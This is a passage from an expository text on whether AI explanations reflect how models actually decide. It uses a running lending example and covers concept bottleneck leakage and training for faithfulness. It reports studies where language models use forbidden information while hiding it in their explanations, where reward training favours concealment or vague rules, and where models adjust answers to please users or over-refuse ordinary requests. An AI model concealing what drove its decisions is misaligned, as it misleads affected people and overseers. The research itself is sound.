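Wiegreffe and colleagues built a pipeline that decides from free-text explanations, using two copies of T5-Base. The first copy learned to write explanations without seeing a label. The second learned to choose a label from human-written explanations without seeing the question, though for the CoS-E dataset it did see the possible answers.

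The researchers then gave the second copy explanations from three sources and counted how often it chose the correct label.

| Dataset | Written by people | Written by the pipeline | Written by a joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e-SNLI* | 97.67% | 89.11% | 90.52% |
| CoS-E, three answers | 84.84% | 53.47% | 62.00% |
| CoS-E, five answers | 68.63% | 45.45% | 53.15% |

The joint model's explanations pointed to the correct label more often, even though it had half as many parameters as the pipeline. The gap was small on *e-SNLI*, perhaps because that dataset has about 549,000 training examples and only three labels. The version of CoS-E with three answer choices per question has 7,610 training examples and thousands of different answers, so a model that never sees the labels has little chance to learn what its explanations should support. These scores measure how well an explanation indicates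 the correct answer, so they don't show that the joint model used its explanations to decide.

Hiding the question also makes the second model less accurate. Someone who reads only that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time has to choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without knowing the question. Even with explanations written by people, letting the second model see the question raised its accuracy from 84.84% to 90.42% with three answers and from 68.63% to 80.84% with five. On *e-SNLI*, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, the gain was only about one point. A lender could let the second model see the application too, but that model could then ignore the explanation.

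The first model in a pipeline may also have decided the answer before the second model runs. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that the first model must implicitly predict a label to have something to explain. It can hardly write that a person holding a stick does not have empty hands unless it has already judged that the two sentences conflict. The second model recovered the label from nearly 98% of the human explanations in *e-SNLI*, so it had very little left to decide. In a lender's pipeline, the first model could decide on a denial because of credit inquiries and then write another reason that usually goes with denials. How it reached its decision would be just as hidden as in a joint model.

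Pipelines work better when the explanation can be an excerpt from the input that contains everything needed for the decision. Many decisions, including most of those in CoS-E, also require knowledge that is not in the input.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model replaces the free text with a list of concepts that users choose. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The model has two stages. The first, g, predicts the concepts ĉ from the X-ray x. The second, f, predicts the grade ŷ from those concepts:

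ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The training data must contain the true concepts c as well as the correct grade y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages, where L_C is the loss for the concepts and L_Y is the loss for the grade:

- In independent training, the first stage minimises L_C(g(x), c), and the second minimises L_Y(f(c), y) using the true concepts.
- In sequential training, the first stage learns in the same way, but the second then learns from its predictions and minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
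- In joint training, both stages learn together and minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

When λ is small, training does little to keep the model's concepts close to the meanings the users intended. The researchers also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
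| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary model without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Deciding from concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where doctors define the grade largely by those same concepts, but it made the bird models less accurate.

The design also lets users correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can set "bone spur" to absent, and the second stage recalculates the grade. In the two-branch version of TED, overwriting the explanation would leave the decision unchanged. In Koh and colleagues' simulation, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten helped the independently trained model most, because its second stage had learned from true concepts.

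Corrections can also show that a concept no longer means what its name suggests. When the researchers trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. The second stage must have been using information in the predicted values other than the concepts.

Koh and colleagues stress that these corrections change a value inside the model, not a fact about the patient. A lender who overwrites "high debt" learns how the second stage uses that concept. If an applicant pays off her debt, the application itself changes, which helps her only if the first stage responds to debt. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input the predicted concepts depended on and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts' meanings, which gives reason to doubt that the first stage would respond to debt.

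### How a concept carries extra information

Most concept bottleneck models pass decimal values from the first stage to the second, and those decimals can contain information beyond the concept. Suppose an expert denies loans to anyone with high debt or a recent missed payment, and a lender trains a model on these decisions with "high debt" as its only concept.

| Applicants | Number | True value of "high debt" | Predicted value | Expert's decision |
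|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, missed payment | 250 | 1 | 0.9 | Deny |
| High debt, no missed payment | 250 | 1 | 0.9 | Deny |
| Low debt, missed payment | 250 | 0 | 0.4 | Deny |
| Low debt, no missed payment | 250 | 0 | 0.1 | Approve |

If the lender counts any value above 0.5 as high debt, the concept is correct for all 1,000 applicants. But the second stage can match the expert every time by denying everyone above 0.3, while debt alone leads to the right decision for at most 750 applicants. The second stage can do better because of leakage, which means that a value labeled as debt also carries information about missed payments, in this case through the difference between 0.4 and 0.1.

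It makes corrections dangerous. An officer reviewing an applicant in the third group sees a value of 0.4, knows the applicant's debt is low, and corrects the value to 0. The correction also erases the information about the missed payment, so the model approves an applicant whom the expert would have denied.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on artificial data with a similar rule, in which the answer was yes if either of two concepts was present. When λ was 0.01, the predicted values for one concept were distributed more like the final answers than like the concept itself. They also describe how this could happen in cancer treatment. A model that recommends treatment from a local biopsy might have concepts for the tumour's grade but none for whether the cancer has spread. It could then learn to record signs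 of spread in the value for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage can also occur without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained the first stage without any information about the final task. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and the second stage should have reached only 50% accuracy. It reached 69%. The first stage gave a slightly higher value for "is a 4" to digits that looked a little like a 4 than to digits that looked nothing like it, and these small differences helped the second stage identify the digit.

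Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing. In another of their tests, the answer depended equally on three concepts, but the model had only two of them. An ordinary network given the true values of those two achieved an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model achieved an almost perfect 0.999 because it had put information about the third concept into its values for the other two.

An obvious remedy is to round every concept to yes or no. In the loan example, 0.4 and 0.1 would both become 0, and the second stage would lose the information about missed payments. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data whose concepts were deliberately useless for the task. Decimal values still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected with useless concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded concepts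 as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the input.

### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts give about the decision beyond what the true concepts give:

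I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the decision, in bits. In the loan example, knowing that an applicant has high debt leaves no uncertainty, and knowing that she has low debt leaves one bit, because the two decisions are then equally likely. The average is 0.5 bits. Knowing the predicted values removes all of this uncertainty, so leakage is 0.5 bits.

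Leakage in real data has to be estimated. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) trains one classifier to predict the decision from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate of leakage is how much better the second classifier predicts the decision. The paper tests this method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but more reliably with some types of classifier than with others. A few estimates were negative, which an amount of information cannot be, so a lender should not read much into small differences.

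Parisini and colleagues instead score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the predicted and true values of a concept reveal about the decision:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Predicted debt removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the lender's decisions, while true debt removes 0.31, so CTL is the difference, 0.50, divided by 0.81, or about 0.62. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about each other than the true ones do. In the paper's experiments, these scores were much better than earlier measures at predicting how well models would respond to corrections. But CTL compares only amounts of information. If a predicted value lost 0.2 bits about debt and gained 0.2 bits about missed payments, CTL would be zero, although the conditional measure would still detect the leak.

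Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure the gap between deciding from predicted concepts and deciding from true ones:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the decision, weakest first.
2. Train one simple classifier on the true value of the weakest concept and another on its predicted value, and record how much better the second one does.
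3. Repeat with the two weakest concepts, then three, and so on up to the full list.
4. Average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and divide by the largest average possible.

Weak concepts should barely help the model decide, so a large gap early in the list is a clear sign of leakage. The loan model would score 1, the maximum, because its predicted debt values close the whole gap between the performance possible with true debt values and perfect performance.

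### The dispute over harmless leakage

Two 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about what to do with leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) treats leakage as a failure of faithfulness. An explanation that cites "athletic performance" is unfaithful if the value with that name also records something else. In one of the paper's models, which sorted news articles into four categories, the "athletic performance" values early in training clearly separated articles on food, music and technology, although athletics has nothing to do with how those topics differ.

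They added a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between what a concept's predicted and true values reveal about the category. This reduced leakage by 73%, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The three distributions for "athletic performance" nearly merged. The researchers also gave the second stage a flexible curve for each concept instead of a single weight, because when the second stage is too simple, the first compensates by leaking.

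They then replaced predicted concepts with true ones, one after another. Only their model kept getting more accurate. A rival model with far more leakage got worse, which suggests that the corrections had destroyed information it relied on. However, the "true" concepts also came from AI models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced the list, and other models scored how closely each article and its picture matched each concept. The result shows that the second stage uses those scores sensibly, but not that an editor would agree with them.

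A model without a bottleneck correctly identified 91.3% of photographs of 15 bird species, while the new bottleneck model identified 79.3%. The three other bottleneck models, which had no leakage penalty, identified between 66.2% and 70.2%, so the bottleneck rather than the leakage penalty seems to account for much of the loss of accuracy.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models without leakage are bound to lose accuracy in practice, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles if none of those concepts covers scales. The paper calls leakage benign if the leaked information covers what the concept list leaves out, and if all the model's information about a listed concept is in the part of the model that a user changes when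 correcting that concept.

To encourage this, he added a loss that measures the model's error when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. He tested it on the 200 bird species with only 22 concepts. The leaky model's second stage received the 22 concept values plus 500 numbers with no assigned meaning.

| | Leaky model | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.31% | 47.61% |
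| Average AUC for concepts | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model was also more accurate than the other when users corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two models that differed only in their random starting points (4.45). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the other and is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

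This is good evidence that a model can use its concepts despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain a given decision. The result held when he varied how many inputs he compared, but a ranking of weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed numbers together contribute to an answer. The large difference in accuracy suggests that the leaky model's answers often depend on them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the model's explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and make many more mistakes.

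Whether a partial explanation is acceptable depends on how people use it. It matters little to a birdwatcher if the model recognised a species partly by something it could not name. But a loan applicant might spend a year paying off the debt that the model cited and still be denied, if the unnamed numbers alone were enough for a denial. Before giving high debt as the reason, a lender with a leaky model could set "high debt" to "no" inside the model and check whether it still denies the application. If it does, debt was not decisive.

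That check relies on the model responding sensibly to changes in single concepts, which later work calls into question. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), by Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues including Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting his two conditions and still perform much worse when someone corrects a concept. For example, a model might underestimate an applicant's debt but offset the mistake through its unnamed numbers. If an officer corrects the debt, the offset remains, and the model counts the missing debt twice.

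The researchers looked for this in bird models with 50 concepts each. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the average error after each correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the models did slightly better once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than before any corrections. Few users would check all 50 concepts, so the error partway through matters more in practice than the error at the end.

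Verghese and colleagues therefore added a loss that penalises any single correction that increases the error. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the worst harm along the way fell by 92.6% on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm was small when averaged over many photographs, but errors in individual cases could still be large. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what mattered for the task, which is when leakage is supposed to be useful.

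### Bottlenecks added to trained models

Labelling every training case with concepts is expensive, so many developers add a bottleneck to an already trained model. They leave the model unchanged, add a small layer that converts its internal values into concept scores, and train a new decision stage on those scores. The concept labels come from a different set of images or from a vision-language model, which relates images to text. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that labels from a vision-language model are only as reliable as that model, which is often OpenAI's CLIP.

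Accurate decisions are not evidence that a model's concepts are right. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random mixtures of a model's internal values. With enough mixtures, the decision stage was nearly as accurate as with real concepts, because it can recover the original values from the mixtures. Suppose a model has two internal values, a and b, and a developer defines "striped" as 2a + b and "furry" as a − b. If "striped" is 7 and "furry" is 2, then a must be 3 and b must be 1, whether or not the two names describe what they measure.

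The researchers then used artificial images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. Since they knew which combination defined each of the 36 classes, they could apply the correct rule to the predicted concepts and compare the result with that of the trained decision stage.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Accuracy of trained decision stage | Accuracy of correct rule |
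|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained decision stage had learned to decode wrong concepts, so it was almost perfect in every case, even when the concepts were so poor that applying the correct rule to them did hardly better than guessing. Grounding DINO's 85% accuracy is misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that rarely detects anything is usually right.

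Random errors in the labels did little damage because they cancelled out during training, but consistent errors carried over into the new layer. For example, if a vision-language model labels every image that contains water as "boat", the new layer learns to do the same.

Debole and colleagues found similar problems in models that learn concepts from vision-language models' labels. On photographs of celebrities, a model trained on labels from Grounding DINO scored 0.98 out of 1 for identifying gender but only 0.32 for the accuracy of its concepts. Its leakage score was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for a model trained on human labels. Low leakage doesn't mean that the concepts are correct, however. On bird photographs, a model trained on labels from CLIP had a leakage score of 0.01 but scored only 0.25 for its concepts.

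Schmalwasser and colleagues' comparison with the correct rule requires true concept labels and a rule for deciding from them. A lender can get both by asking its officers to label the concepts in a sample of applications and write down how those concepts should determine the decision. If the officers' rule works well on their labels but badly on the model's concepts, the concept names in the model's explanations do not mean what the officers think they mean.

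## Training explanations to please users and training them to be faithful

A lender that uses a general-purpose language model usually cannot rebuild the model to decide from a fixed list of concepts, but can train it to explain itself differently. The usual method is preference optimization, often with a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict people's ratings.

People and reward models rate only the text of an explanation, not how the AI system reached its decision. Suppose two models both deny an applicant who has high debt and many credit inquiries. The first denied her because of the debt, the second because of the inquiries. Each model drafts two explanations, one for each reason, and raters prefer the one about debt because it is easier to act on. Training on these ratings makes both models more likely to cite debt, which makes the first model's explanations more faithful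 and the second's less faithful.

The conflict is worse when the user has told the system not to use something, because an explanation that reveals the violation looks worse than one that hides it.

### Using the answer key without saying so

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) built two tasks in which the prompt told the model what not to rely on. In one, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" with the solution, but told the model not to use the book's solutions. In the other, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone with a named profession, such as a toolmaker. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

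To find out whether the model used the forbidden information, the researchers asked again with the solution swapped for one to an unrelated problem, or the profession swapped for a neutral word such as "person". Before any further training, the model solved 74.8% of the problems when its prompt contained the solution and 56.7% when it didn't. Only 1.6% of its explanations acknowledged using the solution.

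Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when it had the forbidden information, and the explanation did not mention using it. By this count, 24.8% of all the maths explanations were unfaithful. At most another 1.6% could have depended on the solution and mentioned using it, so when a correct answer depended on the solution, the explanation omitted this at least 94% of the time.

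The researchers then examined which answers a reward model would score highly. For each of 200 problems, a larger language model wrote one wrong answer and two correct ones, one that acknowledged using the solution and one that didn't. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the reward model gave the correct answer with the acknowledgment a lower score than the one without it. When the prompt didn't forbid it, both correct answers scored well. Penalising a visible violation is sensible, but the reward model could penalise only violations that the answer admitted.

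Next, they had Llama write 10 responses to each question and used a reward model to find the best and worst. They trained Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization and repeated the experiment with a second reward model. The table shows the share of all explanations that were unfaithful. In the rows marked "with disclaimers", the reward model also received information about what the answer depended on.

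| Source of the preferences | Maths problems | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Smaller reward model, with disclaimers | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model, with disclaimers | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Preference training with the larger reward model made explanations less faithful on both tasks, while training with the smaller one hardly changed how often they were unfaithful. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and took the majority answer, the share of unfaithful explanations on the maths task rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. On the pronoun task, it rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. The effect on faithfulness therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores highly.

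These increases could have causes other than more concealment. In maths, the model relied more on the forbidden solutions after training with the larger reward model. Having the solution raised its accuracy by 23.9 percentage points, up from 18.1. The share of explanations that acknowledged using the solution also rose, but only from 1.6% to 4.3%.

The pronoun figures are also less certain. A language model labelled whether each explanation acknowledged a stereotype, and its labels matched the researchers' for only 79 of 100 explanations, compared with 95 of 100 for maths. It tended to mark acknowledgments that were not there, which would make explanations look more faithful than they were.

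### Telling the judge what the answer depended on

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy was to add the disclaimers shown in the table. While preparing the training data, they ran the model again without the forbidden information. If a correct or stereotypical answer then changed, they added a disclaimer to the original response before the reward model scored it. For maths, the disclaimer was an admission that the model had used the solutions. The reward model could then penalise a violation that the explanation had hidden.

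Disclaimers reduced the unfaithful share in most comparisons, and by much more for pronouns than for maths. They had little effect in a separate test where the researchers added them to every response, so the benefit came from the information they carried and not just their wording. A simpler version, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, added a disclaimer after any change in the answer. It was less reliable for maths, where it slightly increased the unfaithful share with the larger reward model.

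This method removes the reward for hiding a violation, but it does not reward admitting one. A response that admitted using the solution received the same disclaimer as one that hid it, so the surest way for the model to score well was to avoid using the solution. With the larger reward model, disclaimers lowered the share of maths explanations that acknowledged the solution from 4.3% to 2.9%. A lender that forbids its system to use an applicant's neighbourhood would want this result, since it cares more about preventing that use than about having the system admit it. If a lender wants the system to report permitted influences accurately, it needs a different reward.

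The lender must also know in advance which influence to look for. Ferreira and colleagues could remove the solution or the profession because they had added it themselves. They describe the need for good counterfactuals as a core challenge, particularly when the influence is subtle.

### Reasons that suit the user's tastes

Some explanation systems are meant to please the user. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Chengkai Wang, 2026) studies recommendations of books, films and local businesses. In one example, a system recommends a prison drama with themes of hope to a viewer who likes light, comforting films. The explanation praises the film's realistic portrayal of suffering. This description is accurate, but the viewer avoids such portrayals. The paper calls such explanations "preference-inconsistent".

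Its system, PURE, looks for chains of facts that connect the recommended item to things the user has liked. It favours specific connections over very general ones, and a language model writes the explanation from the chains PURE keeps. One score measures the share of features in the explanation that the item does not have. Another measures the share that do not resemble anything the user has praised in past reviews.

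For books, 9.8% of the features in PURE's explanations were false, compared with 11.2% for a rival system called G-Refer. The gap was much larger for features that didn't suit the user, at 16.8% for PURE and 45.5% for G-Refer. In comparisons with G-Refer and another rival, people found PURE's explanations more helpful and convincing 52% to 65% of the time, depending on the rival and the type of item.

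The paper treats both scores as measures of faithfulness, but neither uses information about why the system chose the item. Suppose a recommender promotes a film because it is popular. An explanation that cites the film's gentle humour would get a perfect score if the film is funny and the user likes gentle humour. The faithful explanation would be "It's a popular movie", which the paper gives as an example of a generic explanation irrelevant to the user.

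The explanation about humour may well be more useful to someone choosing a film, because she wants to know whether she will enjoy it and can find out by watching it. But the same explanation would mislead a film-maker who wants to know why the system never recommends her work.

### Training on the word that mattered most

Training for faithfulness needs examples or rewards based on the model's own behaviour. Doi and colleagues created examples by erasure. For a text x and the model's decision ŷ, they measured the influence of each word w as

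I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Suppose a model gives "I hate waking up early" a 95% probability of being negative, and 60% when "hate" is blacked out. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.35. If no other word has more influence, the researchers use "hate" to build an explanation in each of the three styles described earlier. The list contains only "hate", the blacked-out copy hides it, and the rewrite replaces it with a word such as "love".

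For each style and task, they trained a separate copy of each of two sizes of the model Tulu 2 on 50,000 such explanations. They mixed in 10,000 examples from the model's original training so that it would not forget other skills. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations passed the tests before and after training.

| Task | List one word | Black out one word | Replace one word |
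|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (Sentiment140) | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Comparing two sentences | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| Sorting news by topic | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

For listed words in the sentiment task, 25.5% is close to the achievable maximum of about 30%. Training on correct answers without explanations did little to improve faithfulness and often reduced it, so the gains came from training on explanations, not just from more training on the task.

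Across both model sizes, 15 of the 18 pass rates rose. The three that fell were the two sentence-comparison rates in the table and the smaller model's rate for listed words on news, which went from 24.8% to 19.9%.

The two declines in the table are partly due to discarding replies in the wrong format, which the model often gave before training. When it had to black out one word in a sentence pair, only 685 of nearly 5,000 replies were kept before training, compared with 4,983 afterwards. The number of explanations that passed therefore rose from about 220 to about 1,520, even though the pass rate fell slightly. The smaller model's decline on news was real, because most of its replies were kept both times and fewer of them passed after training.

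Training also changed the decisions. The larger model's accuracy at comparing sentences fell from 81.4% to between 65% and 70%, depending on the style of explanation. On news, training it to list words reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7%. Doi and colleagues did not consider these drops significant, but they would matter to a lender. The drops also make the faithfulness scores harder to interpret, since a less confident model may change its answers more easily when a word is removed. The sentiment results are more convincing because accuracy on that task rose.

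The researchers found that training in one style of explanation generally improved the others. For example, a model that had learned to list decisive sentiment words also became better at blacking them out and replacing them, which suggests it had learned more than a format. But some comparisons rest on very few replies. After training to list words in news headlines, only one of the larger model's 5,000 blacked-out copies met the format rules.

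Training carried over to new tasks mostly when the explanations were lists of words. Training the larger model to list sentiment words raised its pass rate by 7.2 percentage points for sentence pairs and 4.4 for news. Models trained on blacked-out copies or rewrites struggled to explain their decisions on new tasks.

### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from the reward for each. They inserted something into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. The explanation then earned

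r = 1 if the insertion changed the decision and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true

r = 0 otherwise

The researchers used equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so a model would earn 0.5 on average whether it mentioned every insertion or none. Some insertions were random words, and others were opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The researchers trained separate copies of two models on each kind and scored them with Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. In the table, "New datasets" are ones the models did not train on.

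| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The 0.691 figure is impressive but unusual. For random words, the models' explanations of their decisions on new datasets remained almost unrelated to what had influenced those decisions.

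Training on one kind of insertion barely helped with the other. The clearest sign of transfer was Llama's score of 0.178. According to the paper's text, this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, but the results table lists that score for training on opinions and testing on random words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

The researchers also tried supervised training, teaching the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed its decision. Qwen did this fairly well for random words, with a correlation of 0.552 between its answers and the truth on new questions. But when asked to explain their decisions, these models often gave generic explanations or denied that the word had any effect. A lender could therefore have a model that correctly answers "Did the missed payment change your decision?" but still leaves the missed payment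 out of its letter to the applicant.

An explanation can earn this reward by using the inserted word without attributing the decision to it. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one of the answers. The model switched to a different answer, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model's explanation was that Remy would not worry about accuracy or about organising the directions in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward for using the word, although it did not attribute the decision to it and contradicted the model's answer.

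The scores may also overstate the improvement in explanations. Cheah and colleagues labelled insertions as influential or not based on the model's decisions before training, and did not update the labels as training changed the model. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions moving towards the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model did not mention the insertion. The researchers collected no human ratings, so it is unclear whether users would like the new explanations.

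### Learning to be faithful or learning the test

A model can score better on a faithfulness test by becoming more faithful in general or by learning the particular disclosures that the test rewards. Testing it on something that training did not cover helps tell the two apart.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) provide some of the best evidence on training explanations to be faithful. They rewarded a model's written reasoning if it helped another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one experiment, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question did not. To score well, the reasoning had to reveal whether the cue had affected the answer.

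On one task, training raised the simulator's detection rate for influential cues from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. When a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't, the trained model first argued that eating it was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The gains extended to cues and datasets absent from its training, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than a few set phrases.

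The gains did not extend to cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score, which combines detecting influential cues with avoiding false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Every question had two options, so both kinds of cue could push the model towards the same answer. Similarly, a lender's model might learn to disclose a note that says "deny" but not one that says "do not approve".

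Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as asking it about a different thing. This improved the simulator's accuracy by only about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with cues.

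Doi and colleagues examined the words their trained model chose for signs that it had learned a trick for passing the test. In sentiment explanations that passed, it often listed words such as "not" and "hate". For news, a task it had not trained on, it listed words such as "Iraq" and "Google". The researchers suggest this is evidence against a fixed trick. But a person who knew nothing about the model would probably choose similar words, so the model may have learned which words usually matter for a topic rather than which ones mattered to its own decision. One could test this by training the model on the words that influenced a different model. If it then explained its own decisions equally well, general knowledge could account for the improvement.

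A reward can also favour explanations that are too vague to be proved wrong. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (*Self-CTRL*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to state rules for handling different kinds of request and rewarded rules that matched its behaviour. When they rewarded consistency alone, models often ended up giving "be safe" as their rule for everything. A lender could similarly say "we deny high-risk applicants", which would fit any decision it made.

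Pres and colleagues avoided this by asking for specific conditions and having several model judges with conflicting ethical views assess each rule, because they would disagree about a vague one. The trained model's rules helped an observer predict when it would refuse a request, with a normalised simulatability gain of 0.81, up from −0.09. Testing a rule requires examples of both refusal and compliance, so the method worked less well with Qwen3 8B, which complied with nearly everything.

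Doi and colleagues' results concern which single word matters, and Cheah and colleagues' results concern whether an explanation mentions an inserted factor. Neither set of results shows that an explanation covers everything else that affected a decision. A lender that trains its model with one of these rewards should evaluate it with a different kind of test. The test should also include factors that training never covered, since an applicant is most likely to need the explanation to reveal those.

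### When users prefer the false reason

Faithful explanations are not always less popular. When Admoni and colleagues trained for attribution agreement, annotators found the explanations about as plausible after training as before. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Training on users' ratings can therefore reward an explanation for hiding an error users would want to know about.

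One response is to combine users' ratings with a test of faithfulness:

reward = w × rating + (1 − w) × test result

Suppose a model denied an applicant because of her credit inquiries. Users rate the explanation "too much existing debt" at 0.9 and "too many credit inquiries" at 0.5, while the faithfulness test scores the false reason 0 and the true one 1. If user ratings have weight w and the test has weight 1 − w, the reward is 0.9w for the false reason and 1 − 0.5w for the true one. Training therefore favours the false reason when w is above about 0.71. A developer who increases w to improve customer satisfaction could pass that threshold without noticing, because the ratings would only go up.

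It is safer to discard explanations that fail the test and let users choose among the rest, so that they decide on the length, tone and vocabulary but not on which reason is true. The test still has to catch nearly all the false explanations. Suppose the model drafts five true and five false explanations for each applicant, and the test wrongly passes 10% of the false ones. At least one false explanation will get through for 41% of applicants. If users prefer those, training will teach the model to produce the false explanations that the test misses.

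Ferreira and colleagues warn that preference training without such checks could undo earlier training for faithfulness. A lender that trains its model to disclose what influenced it, and then trains it on customers' ratings of its letters, should repeat the faithfulness tests on the final model.

The lender could also change the decisions to fit the explanation. Pres and colleagues tried this by training Llama to follow the rules it stated. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1% to 10%. The rules remained vague and did not help an observer predict the model's behaviour. Training the rules and the behaviour together made the rules useful for prediction (a simulatability gain of 0.66), and 3.5% of harmful requests succeeded.

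For a lender whose customers want to hear about debt, this would mean making the system base its decisions on debt. "Too much existing debt" would then be a true explanation, and paying off the debt would improve an applicant's chances. But if credit inquiries predict missed payments better than debt does, the lender would make more bad loans or turn away more good customers. It would have to decide whether giving applicants a reason they can act on is worth those mistakes.

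## The reasons lenders and other deployers must give

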